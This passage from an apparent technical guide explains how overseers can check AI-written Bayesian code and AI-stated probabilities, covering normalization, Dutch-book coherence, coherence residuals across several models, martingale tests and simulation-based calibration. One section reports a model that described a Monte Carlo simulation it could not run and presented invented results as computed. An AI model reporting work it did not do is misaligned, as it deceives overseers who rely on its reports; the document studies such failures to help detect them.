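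With a uniform prior on the success rate and two trials, counts of 0, 1 and 2 successes each have a marginal likelihood of 1/3. The probability of one success includes a binomial coefficient of 2, because the success can come on either trial. Code that omits the coefficient gives 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, which add up to 0.833 instead of 1. The omission doesn't change the posterior for the success rate, but it halves the Bayes factor against a correctly coded rival model when the data show one success.

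The number of possible datasets soon becomes too large to list. Twenty yes-or-no observations have more than a million possible sequences. Simulation can be used instead, because an identity due to Alan Turing implies that the average Bayes factor in favour of a model, over datasets simulated from its rival, must be one. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Good Check on the Bayes Factor* illustrates this with two coin tosses. If the rival is a fair coin, zero, one and two heads have probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the correct Bayes factors are 4/3, 2/3 and 4/3, which average to one. If only the uniform-prior model omits the binomial coefficient, the average is again 0.833. If both models omit it, it cancels, so the Bayes factor is correct and the check passes.

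Simulating this average can take very long when a few rare datasets have very large Bayes factors. *Optimality of the Half‑Order Exponent in the Turing–Good Identities for Bayes Factors* (2026) recommends a version of the check that uses square roots. If the Bayes factor is correct, the average of $\sqrt{BF}$ over datasets from the rival model equals the average of $1/\sqrt{BF}$ over datasets from the favoured model. The squares of these quantities then average one, so neither variance can exceed one. In the coin example, both averages should be 0.986, but omitting the coefficient changes them to 0.866 and 1.155.

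### The expected score

Differentiating the normalization condition gives another check. The score is the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to a parameter (with several parameters, it is the gradient). Since $\int p(y \mid \theta)\,dy = 1$ for every $\theta$, the derivative of the integral is zero:

$$0 = \int \frac{\partial p(y \mid \theta)}{\partial \theta}\,dy = \int p(y \mid \theta)\,\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid \theta)}{\partial \theta}\,dy = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid \theta)}{\partial \theta}\right].$$

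To run the check, the overseer simulates many observations at a chosen $\theta$, evaluates the code's score there, and tests whether the average is zero to within simulation error. In the truncation example, the score of the ordinary normal density is $y - \mu$. At $\mu = 0$, its average over positive readings is 0.798, which 10,000 simulated readings would estimate with a standard error of about 0.006. The score of the correct density has an extra term that subtracts this average, bringing it to zero.

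Factors that don't depend on the parameters drop out of the score, so a missing binomial coefficient or $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ doesn't affect it. The score is therefore a better guide than the plain integral to whether a missing factor in the likelihood will bias the posterior, but it can't detect a missing Jacobian in the prior.

The identity holds only if the density is smooth enough to allow differentiation inside the integral and the range of possible data does not depend on the parameter. A uniform distribution between 0 and $\theta$ violates the second condition, and its score is $-1/\theta$ for every observation. The simulator must also be correct. If it omits the cutoff at 0, as the faulty density does, the average score will be zero and the check will miss the error.

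Zou and colleagues use a different test, comparing an AI-written gradient with one derived automatically from the density. This catches calculus errors, but if both gradients start from the same wrong density, they will agree.

### Errors that pass, and the cost in many dimensions

A density can integrate to one and still be wrong. If code uses a variance as the standard deviation, the result is still a normal density, which integrates to one at every parameter value. Normalization checks also miss swapped successes and failures, and a Poisson distribution used for over-dispersed counts.

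The score check can catch the variance mistake if the simulator is independent of the code. When the true standard deviation is 2, the average score for that parameter is −0.75. When it is 1, the average score is zero and the check misses the mistake, because the variance and standard deviation are equal.

The computation needed for integration rises steeply with dimension. Suppose the target is a standard normal density in $d$ dimensions and the proposal is a normal with twice the standard deviation in each direction. To estimate the integral with a standard error of 0.01, importance sampling needs about 5,100 draws in one dimension, 610,000 in ten and 9.5 trillion in fifty.

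Most models don't require this, because their joint density is a product of simple factors, one for each observation or parameter. The overseer can test each kind of factor separately in one or two dimensions. Some tests don't need the normalizing constant. For example, *Testing MCMC code* (Grosse, 2014) tests hand-written sampler updates by comparing ratios of conditional densities with ratios of joint densities, and the constant cancels in both.

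Some densities don't break up this way. In certain models of images and spatial data, each cell of a grid depends on its neighbours, and the normalizing constant is a sum over all possible configurations. With two possible states per cell, a 3-by-3 grid has 512 configurations and a 10-by-10 grid has about $10^{30}$. An overseer can check the small grid exactly, but the result may not carry over to approximations that the code uses only for the large one.

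Marginal likelihoods of large models pose the same problem. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, note that very different algorithms can give nearly the same value even when it is far from the truth. Their method uses data simulated from the model. It moves in small steps from the prior to the posterior to get an estimate that is probably too low, then reverses the steps to get one that is probably too high. The reverse run needs an exact draw from the posterior, which the parameters that generated the data provide. Real data come with no such draw, so the method gives no upper bound for them. On simulated data, an estimate from AI-written code that falls well outside the two bounds is probably wrong.

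## Coherence checks on probabilities that a model states

An overseer can ask an assistant for several related probabilities and test whether they are coherent, meaning that a single probability distribution could assign them all. This works even when the assistant answers in prose and gives no density to integrate. The test compares the answers only with each other, so it also works for events that haven't happened yet.

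### The rules and the Dutch book

Most published checks test one of four rules:

- Normalization, which also applies to coded densities, requires the probabilities of exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility to sum to one.
- Monotonicity requires an event to be no more probable than any broader event that contains it.
- Extensionality requires two descriptions of the same event to have the same probability.
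- The law of total probability requires the probability of an event $X$ to equal its average over the possible values of another variable $z$, weighted by their probabilities: $P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives examples from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered each question in a separate conversation. It put the chance of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election at 50% and the chance of anyone else winning at 55%, which violates normalization. It gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass by a certain date and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%, which violates monotonicity. It also gave a 3% chance of "at least 1,000 deaths" in a conflict between India and Pakistan but a 10% chance of a death toll in "four figures", even though any four-figure toll is at least 1,000.

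Incoherent probabilities, used as betting prices, can guarantee a loss. Suppose an assistant gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two events, exactly one of which must happen. If each probability is the price of a ticket that pays 1 when its event occurs, anyone who buys both tickets pays 1.10 and collects 1, losing 0.10 whichever event occurs. A set of bets that loses money whatever happens is called a Dutch book. If the two prices added up to 0.90, selling both tickets would produce the sure loss. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of probabilities is coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against it, so a search for Dutch books tests all the rules of probability together.

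Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the theorem to measure the size of a violation as the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee per unit of total stake. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, can compute it. Against prices of 0.6 and 0.5, the bettor sells half a ticket on each event, collects 0.55 and pays out 0.50, for a profit of 0.05. The measure also equals the smallest adjustment to the probabilities that restores coherence. Here each probability must fall by 0.05, to 0.55 and 0.45.

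The adjusted forecast is also more accurate whichever event occurs. The sum of squared errors falls from 0.41 to 0.405 if the first event happens, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if the second does. Earlier work on language models used this connection. In 2023, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed consistency checks for evaluating models on tasks with no known answer. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka and a larger group applied betting-based measures to forecasts and built a forecaster that adjusts its own probabilities to remove inconsistencies.

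### The coherence residual

The coherence residual measures a violation of the law of total probability. Suppose an assistant states that $P(z) = 0.3$, $P(X \mid z) = 0.8$ and $P(X \mid \text{not } z) = 0.2$. Together these imply

$$P(X) = 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.38.$$

Asked directly, the assistant gives $X$ a probability of 0.5. The residual is the difference in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log[p/(1-p)]$:

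$$r = \log\frac{0.5}{0.5} - \log\frac{0.38}{0.62} = 0 - (-0.49) = 0.49.$$

Log-odds give more weight to differences near 0 and 1. A move from 1% to 2% counts about as much as one from 33% to 50%, because both roughly double the odds. Near 50%, a log-odds residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

The residual doesn't show which number is wrong. In this example, raising either $P(z)$ to 0.5 or $P(X \mid \text{not } z)$ to 0.37 would remove the discrepancy. Changing $P(X \mid z)$ alone could not, because it would have to be 1.2.

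### Seven models and an unstated variable

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) measured this residual in seven recent models. Each test item gave the model records from which to infer an unstated variable. In one item, three news sources disagreed about whether a textile plant would close, and the model had to judge from their track records how far to trust them. The correct probability of closure was 0.307. One source, the Vigoum Gazette, had reported that the plant would stay open. The probability that the Gazette was careful was 0.258, and the correct probability of closure was 0.114 if it was careful and 0.374 if it was careless. These numbers satisfy the law of total probability, since $0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307$.

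All seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. Potash sent each question in a separate call, so a model's other answers were not in its context. A variable with two possible values takes five calls: one for $P(X)$, two for the probabilities of the values, and two for the probability of $X$ given each value.

A large residual may only mean that the answers change with the wording. Potash therefore asked some of the questions in three wordings. If the residuals are 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1, they average zero and the answers are merely unstable. If they are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, the incoherence persists. An average of three residuals still contains a third of the noise variance $\sigma^2$, so Potash subtracted that amount:

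$$(\text{persistent residual})^2 = \text{mean of } \bar r_i^{\,2} - \frac{\sigma^2}{3},$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the average residual for question $i$ over its three wordings. All the figures below are in log-odds.

| Model | Mean absolute residual | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Rewording noise | Mean error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 | 0.34 |
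| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.64 | 0.50 |

The mean residuals for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 correspond to 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, a difference that is not statistically significant. GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual, but GLM's incoherence comes mostly from unstable answers, so averaging several answers would remove much of it and less of Gemini's. DeepSeek's persistent residual is larger than its mean residual because the persistent measure squares the residuals, which gives more weight to a few large ones. The intervals are wide because the persistent estimates are based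 on only 83 cases.

The models were almost perfectly coherent on the simpler synthetic items that stated every number. They were least coherent on multi-part claims with evidence expressed in words such as "usually", where the mean residual was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

Checking that the probabilities sum to one would have caught little of this, because in every model the probabilities for the unstated variable typically summed to within 0.02 of one. Rescaling them to sum to exactly one lowered the mean residuals by at most 0.07.

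A failed check can sometimes reveal the exact mistake. One item gave a table of batteries from two production lines and asked how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if it were charged slowly, whichever line it came from. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, which is the share that kept their capacity among the batteries technicians had chosen to charge slowly, most of which came from the more durable line. DeepSeek's answers for the two lines implied the correct value, 0.605.

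### Residuals as a warning of error

Larger residuals went with larger errors in every model, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. The direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the residual was above 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1. The residual exceeded 0.5 in only 2 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 130 cases, compared with 32 of Haiku's.

This relationship is partly arithmetic. The residual is the distance between the direct answer and the implied one, so it can't exceed the sum of their distances from the truth. In the worked example, a residual of 0.49 means that at least one of the two answers, 0.5 and 0.38, is wrong by 0.245 or more.

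Deciding which answer to keep is harder. When the residual was above 0.5, the implied answer was closer to the truth than the direct answer in 64% of Gemini's cases but only 28% of Haiku's. Across all cases, the implied answer was closer in only 39% to 49%, depending on the model, so replacing every direct answer with the implied one would often make the answer worse.

### Failures of the simple rules

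Other models do fail normalization. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning switched off. They used 160 items with three possible labels each and asked separately whether each label applied and whether it did not. The sum of the two probabilities differed from one by an average of 0.064 for Jev. For Qwen, the average difference was 0.122 when the model wrote out its probabilities and 0.293 when the researchers calculated them from its internal scores for "yes" and "no".

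With the internal scores, Qwen favoured "no" for both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. Software that acts on any probability above one half would have rejected both. Jev's three label probabilities summed to 1.14 on average instead of 1. Its answers also varied when Li and colleagues repeated a question, but the errors in the sums were about five times as large as that variation could explain.

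Andrews and Sarkar tested more complicated sets of events. They gave 15 models 60 days of returns for a stock and asked in separate queries for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events on the next day. The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, compared with 0.05 in the 0.6 and 0.5 example. Adding events that linked two stocks or several days made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent.

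Irrelevant remarks also made it less coherent. One added note mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70%, and another offered an uninformed guess of 70%. Some of these notes increased the profit about tenfold. Chance variation explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, because 95% of its answers were identical across five repetitions.

### Separate conversations and a single conversation

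Models look much more coherent when they can see their earlier answers. Filbry and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B on ten forecasting scenarios each for normalization, monotonicity and extensionality. When each question had its own conversation, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half of the scenarios. When the questions shared a conversation, violations fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini and one in 30 for Gemma.

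The rates for separate conversations probably overstate the problem. Filbry and colleagues counted every deviation, however small, and used a setting that adds some randomness to the answers. Some of their question pairs are also only loosely connected logically. For example, a court can block a postal rule temporarily without striking it down, so the two events don't have to be equally probable. But the same pairs appeared in both versions of the experiment, so these loose connections don't explain why the rate fell.

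Asking for both probabilities in one conversation weakens the test because the model can make its answers agree without estimating each probability separately. If it has already given an event 0.6, it can subtract from one and give the opposite event 0.4, and the pair will pass whether or not 0.6 was a sensible estimate. A pass then shows mainly that the model can apply the rule. A failure is more serious than one across separate conversations, because the model has contradicted an answer already in the conversation.

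An overseer who wants to test a model should therefore ask for each probability in a separate conversation, and word each question several ways to allow for noise. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) also advises giving the model the same role in every query, because it isn't clear that a model told to be a weather forecaster should agree with one told to be something else. Someone who only wants a usable set of probabilities may do better to ask for them together. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 events into one query, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence fell almost to the level that rounding would produce.

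### Reasoning, code and invented simulations

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models update probabilities correctly on new evidence. They invented worlds with eight fictional proteins and asked the model to work out the posterior from the prior, the distribution of each protein's properties, and the results of up to six experiments. Without reasoning, models often picked the most likely protein but gave it the wrong probability. In a smaller example with four proteins, Gemma gave the leading candidate 0.643 and the runner-up 0.357, but the correct figures were 0.967 and 0.033. When Gemma could reason before answering, it gave exactly the correct figures.

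Potash, by contrast, found no link between the length of a model's reasoning and its coherence. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900 and was no more coherent. The two findings are compatible because Filbry and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning on problems that have an exact solution, whereas Potash compared amounts of reasoning among models that could all reason. Some reasoning clearly helps with calculation, but more may not help with judgements based on vague evidence.

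Reasoning wasn't enough when the posterior had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly recognized that such a problem called for a Monte Carlo simulation, but it had no tool for running code. The summary of its reasoning describes drawing samples and averaging them anyway, and the model then reported probabilities as if they were the result:

| Protein | Gemini without code | Gemini with code | Reference posterior |
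|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.102 | 0.372 | 0.360 |
| Glycorectin | 0.008 | 0.214 | 0.216 |
| Luminase | 0.043 | 0.148 | 0.162 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.847 | 0.266 | 0.261 |

Gemini's invented simulation results sum to exactly one, so a normalization check would accept them. An overseer can guard against invented results by asking for the program behind any reported simulation and running it, or by checking the log for evidence that the code ran. When given a Python tool, Gemini wrote a correct simulation and came close to the reference. Gemma, which had no such tool, recognized that it could not run code and approximated the answer by hand. When Filbry and colleagues told Gemini not to simulate, it also approximated the answer by hand, but it wrongly gave Luminase and Somatoplexin probabilities of zero. No further evidence could have raised either probability, because multiplying zero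 by any likelihood gives zero.

### How probabilities change with evidence

Coherence also limits how a probability can change over time. A Bayesian's current probability must equal the expected value of their probability after seeing new evidence. In the example with 7 successes in 10 trials, the current probability of success is 0.643. One more success would raise it to 0.667, and a failure would lower it to 0.600. The average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities, is $0.643 \times 0.667 + 0.357 \times 0.600 = 0.643$. This is the law of iterated expectations, and a sequence of probabilities that obeys it is a martingale.

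An overseer can test an assistant by asking for its current probability that a hypothesis is true, the probability of each possible test result, and the probability it would give the hypothesis after each result. Suppose the assistant gives 60% now, rates the two possible results as equally likely, and gives 80% after one and 50% after the other. The two later probabilities average 65% rather than 60%, so the answers are incoherent.

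He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked instead at how probabilities changed during a model's written reasoning. They fitted the regression

$$\Delta b = \beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \varepsilon,$$

where $b_{\text{prior}}$ is the starting probability and $\Delta b$ is the change. The slope $\beta_1$ should be zero. A positive slope means that probabilities which start high tend to rise relative to those which start low, a pattern that He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A second language model read the reasoning and estimated the probabilities.

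When a model reasoned alone, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 per reasoning step for forecasting questions and 0.103 for disputed opinions. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, none of the slopes differed significantly from zero. The experiment used older models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the same regression to agents that make a series of decisions in biochemistry, and treats a negative slope as a sign of over-reaction.

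A positive slope can appear even when a model updates correctly, if its starting probabilities are too cautious. Suppose events it initially puts at 60% happen 80% of the time, and events it puts at 40% happen 20% of the time. Good evidence will then push the high probabilities up and the low ones down. The regression therefore tests the starting probabilities along with the updates. The iterated-expectation test avoids this problem because it uses only the model's own stated numbers. However, He et al. found that steeper slopes went with less accurate forecasts, which makes harmless early caution a less likely explanation for their results.

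A model's probabilities can drift without new evidence. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. An overseer who repeats a question within one conversation may therefore be measuring this drift.

### Coherent answers that are wrong

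More coherent models also tend to forecast more accurately. Across the 15 models tested by Andrews and Sarkar, the rankings for coherence and forecast accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. But coherence only requires a model's answers to be consistent with each other, so a coherent forecast can still be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

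A mistake that affects all the answers in the same way leaves no residual. Suppose the correct value of $P(z)$ in the earlier example is 0.6, but the model misreads the evidence and uses 0.3 throughout. Its direct answer and its implied answer are then both 0.38, while the correct probability is 0.56. Potash's results include many similar errors. Even when residuals were at most 0.1, the direct answers were wrong by an average of 0.21 to 0.41 log-odds, or about 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%. Some of that error comes from vague words like "usually", which a model can reasonably translate into different numbers.

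Forcing a model to be coherent can make its answers less useful. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for language models to take in evidence and measured each method's "information processing gap", its deviation from a Bayesian update. Some methods were nearly Bayesian, but those that departed from Bayes' rule often did better on tasks that used the resulting probabilities. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' assumptions about the world were wrong. Exact updating carries the errors in those assumptions through to the answer, while a rough rule may happen to compensate for them.

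Stated probabilities may also leave out information a model uses elsewhere. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability reflected everything the model had inferred about the diagnosis, also knowing the decision would not help predict the patient's true condition. Knowing the decision did help, although the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

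## Simulating data and recovering the parameters

Coherence checks can't catch answers that are consistent but wrong, because they have no true value to compare against. With simulated data, the true values are known. The overseer chooses parameter values, simulates a dataset from them, runs the AI-written analysis on that dataset, and checks whether it recovers the chosen values. This procedure, called parameter recovery, needs a second program, the generator, to simulate the data. The generator is usually short, because simulating from a model is much easier than fitting it.

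### A single run

In a simple example, a model has one parameter $\theta$, with a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one observation $y$, which is normal with mean $\theta$ and standard deviation 1. The posterior is then normal with mean $y/2$ and variance 0.5, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.707$. If the assistant's code computes the variance correctly but reports it as the standard deviation, its 95% interval is $y/2 \pm 0.98$ instead of $y/2 \pm 1.39$.

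If the overseer simulates from $\theta = 0.8$ and gets $y = 1.4$, the correct interval runs from −0.69 to 2.09 and the faulty one from −0.28 to 1.68. Both contain 0.8, so the faulty program passes. When the true value is drawn from the prior, the faulty interval contains it 83% of the time and the correct one 95% of the time, so a single run hardly distinguishes them. An overseer who initially puts the probability of this mistake at 30% should lower it to 27% if the interval contains the true value and raise it to 59% if it doesn't.

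Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, use the same model to criticize single runs, but they make the same mistake as in this example by giving the posterior variance, 0.5, as the standard deviation. For a true value of 0 and an observation of 2.1, this puts the true value more than two standard deviations from the mean and makes a correct program look wrong. With the right standard deviation, the true value is only 1.48 standard deviations away, inside the 95% interval. Their general point about single runs still holds, because a correct 95% interval misses the true value one time in twenty. A program that wrongly sets both variances to 10 would also pass this check easily, since its interval is more than three times too wide.

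Simpson (2018), in the blog post *better check yo self wreck yo self*, goes further, writing that recovering parameters from simulated data "literally checks nothing". A reader replied that the procedure catches plenty of bugs, even if it can't validate an algorithm on its own. The reader is right about gross errors. Suppose a program swaps successes and failures, and the overseer gives it 1,000 simulated trials with a true success rate of 0.7. The program will return an estimate near 0.3 with a standard deviation of about 0.015, so one run is enough to expose the error.

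### Coverage over many runs

Repeating the simulation gives much stronger evidence. In 100 runs, the correct program should miss the true value about 5 times and the faulty one about 17 times. Flagging any program with 11 or more misses would catch the faulty one about 95% of the time and wrongly flag the correct one about 1% of the time. A few runs aren't enough. In Modrák (2022), *Simulation-based calibration checking in model development workflow*, after eight fits of one model, the true coverage of a nominal 90% interval could still have been anywhere between 40% and 93%.

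The true values should come from the prior, because, as Gelman and colleagues point out, Bayesian intervals are only guaranteed to have the right coverage when averaged over it. At any single true value, even a correct program can have coverage well above or below 95%:

| True value of $\theta$ | Coverage of correct 95% interval | Coverage of faulty 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 95.0% |
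| 1 | 96.2% | 83.0% |
| 2 | 78.0% | 48.4% |
| Drawn from the prior | 95.0% | 83.4% |

If an overseer simulated every dataset from $\theta = 0$, which might seem a natural choice, the faulty program would have perfect coverage and the correct one would not.

In *Approximate posterior recalibration*, Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026) use simulations of this kind to repair intervals as well as test them. They took the same normal model, made its posterior three times too narrow, and used the distances between the true values and the posterior means to calculate how much to widen it. The resulting factor of 3.08 brought the coverage of the 95% intervals to 95.1%. The repair is meant for fast approximations that analysts already expect to be too narrow. If an unknown bug is making the intervals too narrow, widening them can restore their average coverage without fixing the bug.

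### Simulation-based calibration

Counting how often one interval contains the true value throws away information, such as whether the true value tends to be above or below the interval. Simulation-based calibration (SBC) uses the true value's position among all the posterior draws:

1. Draw a true value from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset from that value.
3. Run the analysis on the dataset and take $M$ independent draws from the posterior it returns.
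4. Count the draws that are smaller than the true value. This count, the rank, is a whole number from 0 to $M$.
5. Repeat the first four steps many times and plot a histogram of the ranks for each parameter.

If the analysis is correct, every rank from 0 to $M$ is equally likely. In a small example from Stan's *Simulation-Based Calibration*, the true mean is 1.01 and the four posterior draws are 1.07, −0.32, −0.99 and 1.51. Two draws are smaller than the true value, so the rank is 2. Over many simulations, each rank from 0 to 4 should occur a fifth of the time.

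The ranks are uniform because the true value is itself a draw from the posterior. Steps 1 and 2 produce a pair $(\theta, y)$ from the joint distribution, which has two equivalent factorizations:

$$p(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta) = p(y)\,p(\theta \mid y).$$

On the right-hand side, the dataset is drawn first, and the parameter is then drawn from the posterior given that dataset. In the normal example, among simulations that give $y$ close to 2, the true values have a mean of about 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.707, which matches the posterior for $y = 2$. A correct analysis adds $M$ more draws from the same posterior. The true value is then one of $M + 1$ independent draws from one distribution, so it is equally likely to take any position when they are sorted.

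Talts and colleagues prove the same result by integration. Let $p$ be the posterior probability of a value below the true one. Each of the $M$ draws falls below the true value with probability $p$, so the rank $r$ has a binomial distribution. Since the true value is a posterior draw, $p$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and averaging over it gives

$$\Pr(r) = \int_0^1 \binom{M}{r} p^r (1-p)^{M-r}\,dp = \frac{1}{M+1}.$$

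### Reading the histogram

The shape of the histogram gives a clue to what is wrong:

- A U shape means that the posteriors are too narrow, so the true value too often lies near the edge of the draws or beyond them. For the program that reports 0.5 as the standard deviation, the lowest and highest tenths of the ranks each contain about 18% of the simulations instead of 10%.
- A hump in the middle means that the posteriors are too wide. If the program reported a standard deviation of 1, each outer tenth would contain only about 3.5%.
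- A slope means bias. If the program added 0.5 to every draw, too many draws would be above the true value, and the true value would rank low. The lowest tenth would contain about 28% of the simulations and the highest about 2%. If the draws were too small, the histogram would slope the other way.

A U shape, or spikes at the ends, can also appear when the program is correct but its MCMC draws depend on each other. A short chain may stay in one part of the posterior, and the true value then often lies outside all the draws. The usual remedy is thinning, running the chain for longer and keeping only widely spaced draws. Talts and colleagues thin according to the effective sample size, an estimate of how many independent draws would carry the same information as the chain. If 10,000 draws have an effective sample size of 1,000, they keep every tenth draw. If a chain mixes so poorly that the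 overseer can't get even 100 nearly independent draws in a reasonable time, Simpson considers SBC a waste of effort, because the sampler has already failed more basic checks.

### From quantiles to ranks

*Validation of Software for Bayesian Models Using Posterior Quantiles* (Cook, Gelman and Rubin, 2006) introduced an earlier form of this test. The test recorded the proportion of posterior draws below the true value and checked whether these proportions were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Unlike a test John Geweke published in 2004, it required no change to the sampler.

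Cook and colleagues tested this method on a hierarchical model with planted errors, using only 20 simulated datasets for each error. In one version of the program, the update for the overall mean used 5 instead of $5^2$, another confusion between a standard deviation and a variance. The test statistics were extreme for the overall mean and for a ratio that included it, which pointed to the faulty part of the code.

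The original method was flawed because its proof assumed an unlimited number of posterior draws. With a finite number, the proportion can be exactly 0 or 1, which the test converted to an infinite value. Dependence between MCMC draws distorted the results further. When Simpson, Talts and their co-authors applied the method to models they knew were correct, it kept reporting problems. Gelman published a correction in 2017, and in 2018 Talts and colleagues replaced the proportions with ranks, which are exactly uniform for any number of independent draws.

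### Two programs and a choice of test quantity

*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2023) describes SBC as a comparison between two implementations of one model, the generator and the fitting program with its algorithm. Non-uniform ranks show that the two don't match, but not which one is wrong.

Stan's guide contains an accidental example. It presents a check that passes on normally distributed data, but the printed code draws the data from a Student-t distribution, which produces more extreme values. Running that code would give ranks for the standard deviation that are far from uniform, even though the fitting program is correct.

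The errors SBC can detect depend on the test quantity, the number whose rank the overseer records. Most early users recorded only the ranks of the parameters. A program that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior passes every such test. In the normal example, its draws and the true value all come independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the ranks are uniform. Several published papers concluded from this that SBC could never detect such a program.

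Modrák and colleagues show that the check can detect an analysis that returns the prior as its posterior, if the test quantity also depends on the data. The most useful choice is the joint likelihood, the probability density of the whole simulated dataset at a given parameter value. The true value generated the dataset, so it tends to fit the dataset better than a random draw from the prior. In the normal example, the true value has a higher likelihood than a draw from the prior about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a draw from the correct posterior.

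Splitting the simulations by the sign of $y$ also exposes the fault. The true value tends to have the same sign as $y$, so it tends to rank high among draws from the prior when $y$ is positive and low when $y$ is negative. These errors cancel in the combined histogram.

Modrák and colleagues tested several faulty programs on a model with two correlated parameters:

| Fault in the program | Ranks of each parameter | Ranks of the joint likelihood |
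|---|---|---|
| Returns the prior | Uniform | Clearly wrong after a handful of simulations |
| Ignores one of 3 observations | Uniform | Clearly wrong after about 20 |
| Ignores one of 20 observations | Uniform | Only slightly off after 1,000 |
| Ignores the correlation between the parameters | Uniform | Wrong relatively quickly |

When the program ignored one of 20 observations, the likelihood of that observation alone exposed the problem much sooner than the joint likelihood. An overseer who suspects a faulty loop or index could therefore test the first and last observations separately.

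### When the joint likelihood misses the error

The joint likelihood can also miss errors, particularly in the prior. Suppose the assistant leaves out the line `theta ~ normal(0, 1);`. Stan then uses a flat prior for $\theta$, and the program returns a normal posterior with mean $y$ and standard deviation 1, although the correct mean is $y/2$. But the distance from $y$ to the true value has the same distribution as the distance from $y$ to each draw, so the ranks are uniform for both $\theta$ and the joint likelihood.

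The prior density works as a test quantity here because draws from the faulty program are farther from zero than the true value about 70% of the time, so their prior density is usually lower. Pooling the draws from all the simulations would also expose the error. Draws from a correct program, averaged over simulated datasets, must follow the prior, which has a variance of 1, but the pooled draws from this program have a variance of 3. Modrák and colleagues point out that this pooled comparison is a different check from SBC, although many papers confuse the two. They suspect that it adds little in practice, because most programs that only it would catch are contrived. But forgetting the prior line is an ordinary mistake, and the pooled comparison needs no extra fits.

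The prior density also worked better than the joint likelihood in a real case from a Stan user forum. The user wanted to estimate a set of increasing proportions that sum to one. One proposed program had the wrong exponent in its Jacobian, but its results were only somewhat biased, so a casual look would probably have missed the error. The ranks of the smallest proportion and of the prior density revealed it quickly, while the ranks of the joint likelihood took far longer.

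Modrák and colleagues prove that one test quantity, the ratio of the correct posterior density to the program's, will expose any difference between the two. Calculating that ratio requires the correct posterior, so it isn't a practical test. They recommend checking each parameter and the joint likelihood by default, plus a few quantities that matter for the particular analysis. Adding many more increases the risk of false alarms. With 20 independent test quantities, each tested at the 5% level, a correct program would fail at least one test 64% of the time.

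### Building a model in small steps

Modrák's notebook supplies the code for a chapter on SBC in the 2026 book *Bayesian Workflow*. In the notebook, he builds a model of animal droppings left at different sites by two subspecies, one of which leaves more than the other. One part of the model estimates the average count for each subspecies, and another uses site features such as altitude to predict which subspecies was there. Modrák tests each part separately before combining them, because bugs are much easier to find in a small program.

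The first draft of the counting part assumed that the same subspecies had visited every site. Fitting one simulated dataset exposed this error, because the sampler gave warnings and a plot showed that the fit had given no information about the mixture of subspecies.

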